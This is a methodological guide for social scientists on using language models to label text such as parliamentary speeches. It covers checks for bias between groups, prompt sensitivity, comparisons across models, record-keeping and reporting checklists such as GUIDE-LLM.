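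Preregistration is easier to get around when a language model labels the data than in an experiment with people, who have to take part before there is anything to analyse. A researcher can have a model label an existing archive in an afternoon, look at the result and then register a plan that produces it. Even an honest plan only fixes the model's configuration in advance, and that configuration may be biased.

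Writing the plan takes perhaps a day or two, and it doesn't replace keeping records. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) was preregistered, with the documents published in full, but no model identifiers, prompts or settings were logged for the step in which language models extracted claims from the sources. The paper acknowledges this and releases the extracted claims, so readers can check them against the sources but can't repeat the extraction.

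### Comparing errors across groups

Next, she compares the model's labels with human labels separately for each party. Abdurahman and colleagues illustrate the danger of skipping this check with a 2020 study of how language models rated sentences about disability. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62 and "I am a tall person" scored 0.03. A researcher using that model to compare the toxicity of disabled and non-disabled people's writing would have found a difference that came from what they wrote about.

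The comparison is more sensitive if the researcher looks at missed cases and false alarms separately. In the earlier two-group example, Model A found 90% of the true cases in group 1 and 70% in group 2, which created a false gap of 4 points. If people code 250 texts from each group, and 50 in each group are true cases, Model A should miss about 5 of them in group 1 and 15 in group 2.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Standard error |
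|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | +2 points | −2 points | 4 points | 2.5 points |
| Share of true cases found | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 points | 7.7 points |

The difference in average error is not statistically significant, because random false alarms add noise to it. The difference in the share of true cases found is significant, and she can also use it to see what to fix. To detect the 4-point difference in average error 80% of the time, she would need about 780 coded texts per group. At a minute per text, one person would need just over eight hours to code 250 texts per group and 26 hours to code 780.

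A non-significant difference doesn't show that the model treats the groups alike. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error runs from about −1 to 9 points, so she should report the interval and not just that the model passed. The test also misses mistakes that the coders also make and differences between groups she didn't compare.

She should also count refusals and unreadable answers by party at this stage, which takes almost no extra work. Desai and colleagues mention one flagship-journal paper in which removing refusals did not affect the overall results. Another paper's analysis suggested that refused texts contained no clear signal to measure. Neither finding necessarily holds for other texts.

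### Changing cues that should not matter

Party names changed the labels in the Austrian experiment, so the researcher should check whether they also do so in her speeches. She takes 500 speeches from each party, replaces the names of parties and their leaders with neutral placeholders, and has the model relabel them. She also has it relabel the originals, because some labels may change between identical runs.

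The test checks whether removing the names moves the labels in different directions for the two parties. If it lowers the share labelled right-wing by 3 points for Conservatives and raises it by 1 point for Labour, the names account for 4 points of the gap. That isn't necessarily an error, since the name may have helped the model work out what an ambiguous sentence meant. To find out, the researcher would need human coders to read some of the speeches whose labels changed, with and without the names. The test also can't remove everything that reveals a party, such as a favourite slogan.

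Prompt layout can also have a large effect. Abdurahman and colleagues cite an extreme case in which removing colons and line breaks from the answer template changed a model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Trying two or three layouts on the same sample would reveal a problem of that size.

A speech's label also should not depend on the other speeches in the same request. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) argues against sending texts one at a time. Abdurahman and colleagues are more cautious, because the texts in a batch can affect one another's labels. They suggest checking on a subset whether the resulting errors are related to the study's variables. A researcher who batches speeches to save money should at least shuffle them first. If each request contained speeches from only one party, any influence between them would look like a difference between the parties.

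All this requires only a few thousand extra labels. Gilardi and colleagues paid less than $0.003 a label in 2023. At that price, relabelling the 1,000 speeches twice would cost under $6, although long speeches would cost more.

### Rerunning the estimate with other models

She then has other models label all 10,000 speeches and runs the same regression on each set of labels. The models should come from different providers. She should first use the fixed prompt unchanged. If a model does badly, she can adapt the prompt using the development speeches, but she should report the results from both prompts.

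Rerunning an analysis with one extra model is a weak test of whether the result depends on the choice of model. In Yang and Wang's reanalysis of Russian television news, two of the eight models reversed the published result. If a researcher had started with one of the other six and added models at random from the remaining seven, she would have missed the reversal 71% of the time with one extra model, 48% with two and 14% with four. Even using many models would not reveal an error that they all share.

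At least one of the models a researcher tests should be open-weight, and she should keep a copy of it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of how consistently language models describe the structure of prompts, reports that ten of the fifteen models it names could no longer be queried on 17 August 2026. One of the ten was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model that had been retired a month earlier, but anyone who had downloaded it could still run it. At 16 bits per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk.

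At the 2023 price, running each proprietary model on the full archive would cost less than $30. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* notes that OpenAI charges half price for requests that can wait up to 24 hours. Setting up the open-weight model will probably take the researcher more time than money, unless she needs a model too large for her own computer.

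### Reading five estimates

Suppose she chose Model A in advance for the headline result and now has estimates from five models. People have also coded 250 speeches from each party. The third column shows how much each model overstates the gap in those speeches, and the last column gives the model's estimate minus that amount.

| Model | Gap in the model's labels | Overstatement in the coded sample | Corrected gap |
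|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen in advance) | 11 points | 2 points | 9 points |
| B | 16 points | 5 points | 11 points |
| C | 8 points | 0 points | 8 points |
| D | 6 points | −1 point | 7 points |
| E (stored open-weight model) | 3 points | −7 points | 10 points |

Without the human codes, she could report that every model she tried labelled Conservative speeches right-wing more often than Labour speeches, and that the size of the gap depended heavily on the model. All five uncorrected gaps are positive and statistically significant, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 points. She couldn't present Model A's 11 points, with an interval of about 9 to 13, as the gap between the parties, because the other four estimates all fall outside that interval.

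The range from 3 to 16 points describes these five models and is not a confidence interval. The true gap could lie outside it if the models share an error. Their agreement on the sign is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true gap were zero and each model were equally likely to err in either direction, five independent models would agree on the sign one time in 16, and models that share errors would agree more often.

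The five estimates average 8.8 points, which is close to the corrected gap from Model A. But she could tell the average was close only because she had the human codes.

She can claim more with the human codes. If Model A mislabels 8% of the speeches in each party, its corrected gap of 9 points has a standard error of about 2.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 14. She can report that Conservative MPs take right-wing economic positions more often, if the coders applied her definition correctly. She can't claim that the gap is at least 5 points, even though it is larger than that in the labels from four of the five models.

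The corrected gaps are much closer together than the uncorrected ones, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from labelling errors that the human codes could measure. All five corrected gaps depend on the same 500 human codes, so they are not separate confirmations. The headline figure should remain the one from Model A, even if another corrected gap suits her argument better.

She can justify dropping Model E only if it failed a standard she set in advance, such as finding at least 70% of the right-wing speeches in each party. Its low uncorrected estimate isn't a sufficient reason. If Model E had given a negative gap, she couldn't have claimed to know the gap's direction from the models alone. With the human codes, she could still report the corrected result from Model A, but she should read some of the speeches that the two models labelled differently to find out why.

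The paper should report every estimate, whatever the outcome. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* observes that most studies report results from a single selected prompt, so readers can't tell whether another prompt would have changed the results. A full table in an appendix takes little time to produce. A researcher could still leave runs out of it, but she would then be making a false statement about what she did.

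### What a paper should record

Each item in a good record helps a reader check for a particular failure.

| What to record | What a reader can detect |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and dates of use | An update during the study, or training data that may include later events |
| How the researcher reached the model, and its numerical precision | Automatic routing between models, or a compressed copy that may answer differently |
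| Full prompts, including system instructions and examples | A definition that differs from the one in the paper, or a cue that favours one answer |
| Temperature, reasoning settings, answer limit, batching and number of runs | Answers cut off too early, influence between texts, or results from one unusual run |
| Parsing rule | Valid answers that the software misread or discarded |
| Refusals and unusable answers, by group | Missing labels that affect one group more than another |
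| Raw outputs, with an identifier for each text | Parsing mistakes, and individual labels that look wrong |
| Human labels and how the researcher chose the texts | Unequal error rates, or a sample that can't support the correction |
| Rejected models and prompts, with their estimates | A search for a preferred result |

Raw outputs are especially useful because researchers can still examine them when the model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* audits seven of its own claims and assumptions and finds that only one remains strongly supported. Because its authors had kept the individual outputs as well as the summary scores, they could find every failure without collecting new data.

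*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* supplies Python and R code that automatically saves each prompt, model name, setting and answer. Saving these during the run is far easier than reconstructing them later. The logs may contain private or copyrighted text, so the researcher may have to remove some of it before publishing the logs. If she can't release the texts, she can still release their labels and identifiers.

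### Where the published guidance differs

The main reporting standard for the social sciences is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist with 14 core items and eight optional ones. *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, introduced it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026. According to GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel*, 80 researchers from psychology, political science, economics, computer science and other fields developed it. The checklist's instructions recommend filling it in during the study.

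GUIDE-LLM specifies what to disclose, while Abdurahman and colleagues also specify what researchers should do. They agree on most of the basic information to record but differ on testing.

| Subject | Abdurahman and colleagues | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and date | Required | Core item |
| Prompts and settings | Required | Core items |
| Handling of unusable answers | Required, including whether exclusions could bias the result | Core item |
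| Comparison with human labels | Required where possible | Core item, but "No" is an acceptable answer |
| Reasons for choosing the model | Required if the model changes over time or others can't use it | Optional for every model |
| Results from another model | Optional | Optional |
| Errors that differ between groups | Recommended | Optional |
| Preregistration | Optional | No separate item, but researchers should say whether they planned prompt changes in advance |

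A researcher could therefore complete every core item in GUIDE-LLM for a study whose result would reverse with another model. The core items include the exact prompt and version, which would help someone else discover the reversal, but that person would have to rerun the study with another model. The optional items on other models and on bias between groups address much more directly whether the finding depends on the model. Journals would do better to require both for studies that report a difference between groups.

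A journal could require the two items only when a model's labels or simulated answers support a main claim. It is reasonable to keep them optional otherwise, because GUIDE-LLM also covers chatbots that talk to participants, help with writing, and studies of language models themselves, where these tests may not apply. A long compulsory checklist would also encourage people to fill it in carelessly.

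The guidance differs most on proprietary models. McLoughlin et al. and Stoltz et al. prefer open models by default. Michaelov et al. consider closed models unsuitable for science, with some exceptions, and recommend giving specific reasons for choosing any model, open or closed. Abdurahman et al. accept a proprietary model if researchers justify giving up some reproducibility for better performance, and they expect reviewers to weigh that justification.

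A written justification for choosing a model is useful if it rests on a comparison using the study's own texts. Otherwise it is likely to repeat the model's general reputation, as in many of the flagship-journal papers. Readers learn more from an estimate made with a stored open-weight model, because it shows whether the choice of a proprietary model affected the finding. Findings from open-weight models need the same test, since an open-weight model can be just as unrepresentative as a proprietary one.

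Camuffo and colleagues go further on variation than either checklist. Their protocol sets in advance how many prompts, repeated runs and models to use, and how to combine the answers. They also list uses for which researchers should not rely on model labels at all, including decisions about individuals, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, and tasks that depend on cultural knowledge a model may lack. A combined answer can hide differences between models, so a researcher who follows the protocol should also publish the separate estimates.

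Researchers also disagree about definitions. Desai and colleagues want every paper to define its concept precisely, but they don't think the prompt always has to include the full definition. They cite research by Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith in which detailed definitions sometimes made a model's labels worse. If the prompt and the codebook differ for this reason, the paper should include both, and the human labels should follow the codebook.

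### How often researchers comply

The flagship-journal papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed often left out the exact prompt, model version or settings. Validation was also usually narrow. Of the 42 measurement tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind, most often a comparison with other labels of the same concept. In 16 of the 50 tasks, those other labels came at least partly from another computer program. When researchers used an off-the-shelf program to produce them, they mostly didn't check that it worked on their texts. One paper used a language model to label headlines for four concepts but validated only the most important one.

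*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92% |
| At least one setting | 70% |
| Exact wording of prompts | 70% |
| Reasons for the prompt's design | 59% |
| Results from different prompts | 44% |
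| Prompting as a possible threat to the findings | 23% |
| Exact model version | 16% |

The last figure probably makes reporting look somewhat worse than it was. Korn and colleagues counted only a dated or numbered snapshot as an exact version, while the name and size of an open-weight model may be enough to identify it. But the most common models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for which a general name could cover several snapshots. The papers date from 2022 to 2025, before much of the current guidance existed. Korn and colleagues also surveyed 105 members of the conferences' programme committees, who help decide which papers to accept, and found that they expected much fuller reporting of versions than authors provided.

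Papers often omit test dates too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviewed papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full text gave the date of the test. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% stated whether this feature was on. The reviewed papers evaluate models rather than use them to label data, so the rates may differ in social science. The low rates are still concerning, because a paper that evaluates a model has more reason to describe it carefully than one that only uses it as a tool.

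It is too early to tell whether GUIDE-LLM will improve matters. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) includes a completed checklist. The answer on human validation is "Yes", but according to the explanation, the first author did the checking alone, without formal labelling. That is defensible for this study because its subject was the models' responses, which needed no labels. In a study of speeches, the same "Yes" could hide a very weak check, so reviewers have to read the explanations as well as the answers.

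Researchers don't have to use the checklist just because a journal published it. In July 2026, Desai and colleagues were still calling on journals to set explicit rules for measurements made with language models. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a separate 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test what models can do. They want funders to require such disclosure as a condition of grants and to help pay for access to models, which would make it easier to require researchers to use several.

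Abdurahman and colleagues describe how reviewers for Association for Computational Linguistics conferences rate how easily others could reproduce a paper, so missing instructions can lower its score. A social science journal could also enforce reporting without rerunning a whole study. An editor could ask for the raw outputs and code, check that they reproduce the published regression, and use the stored open-weight model to relabel a few hundred texts.
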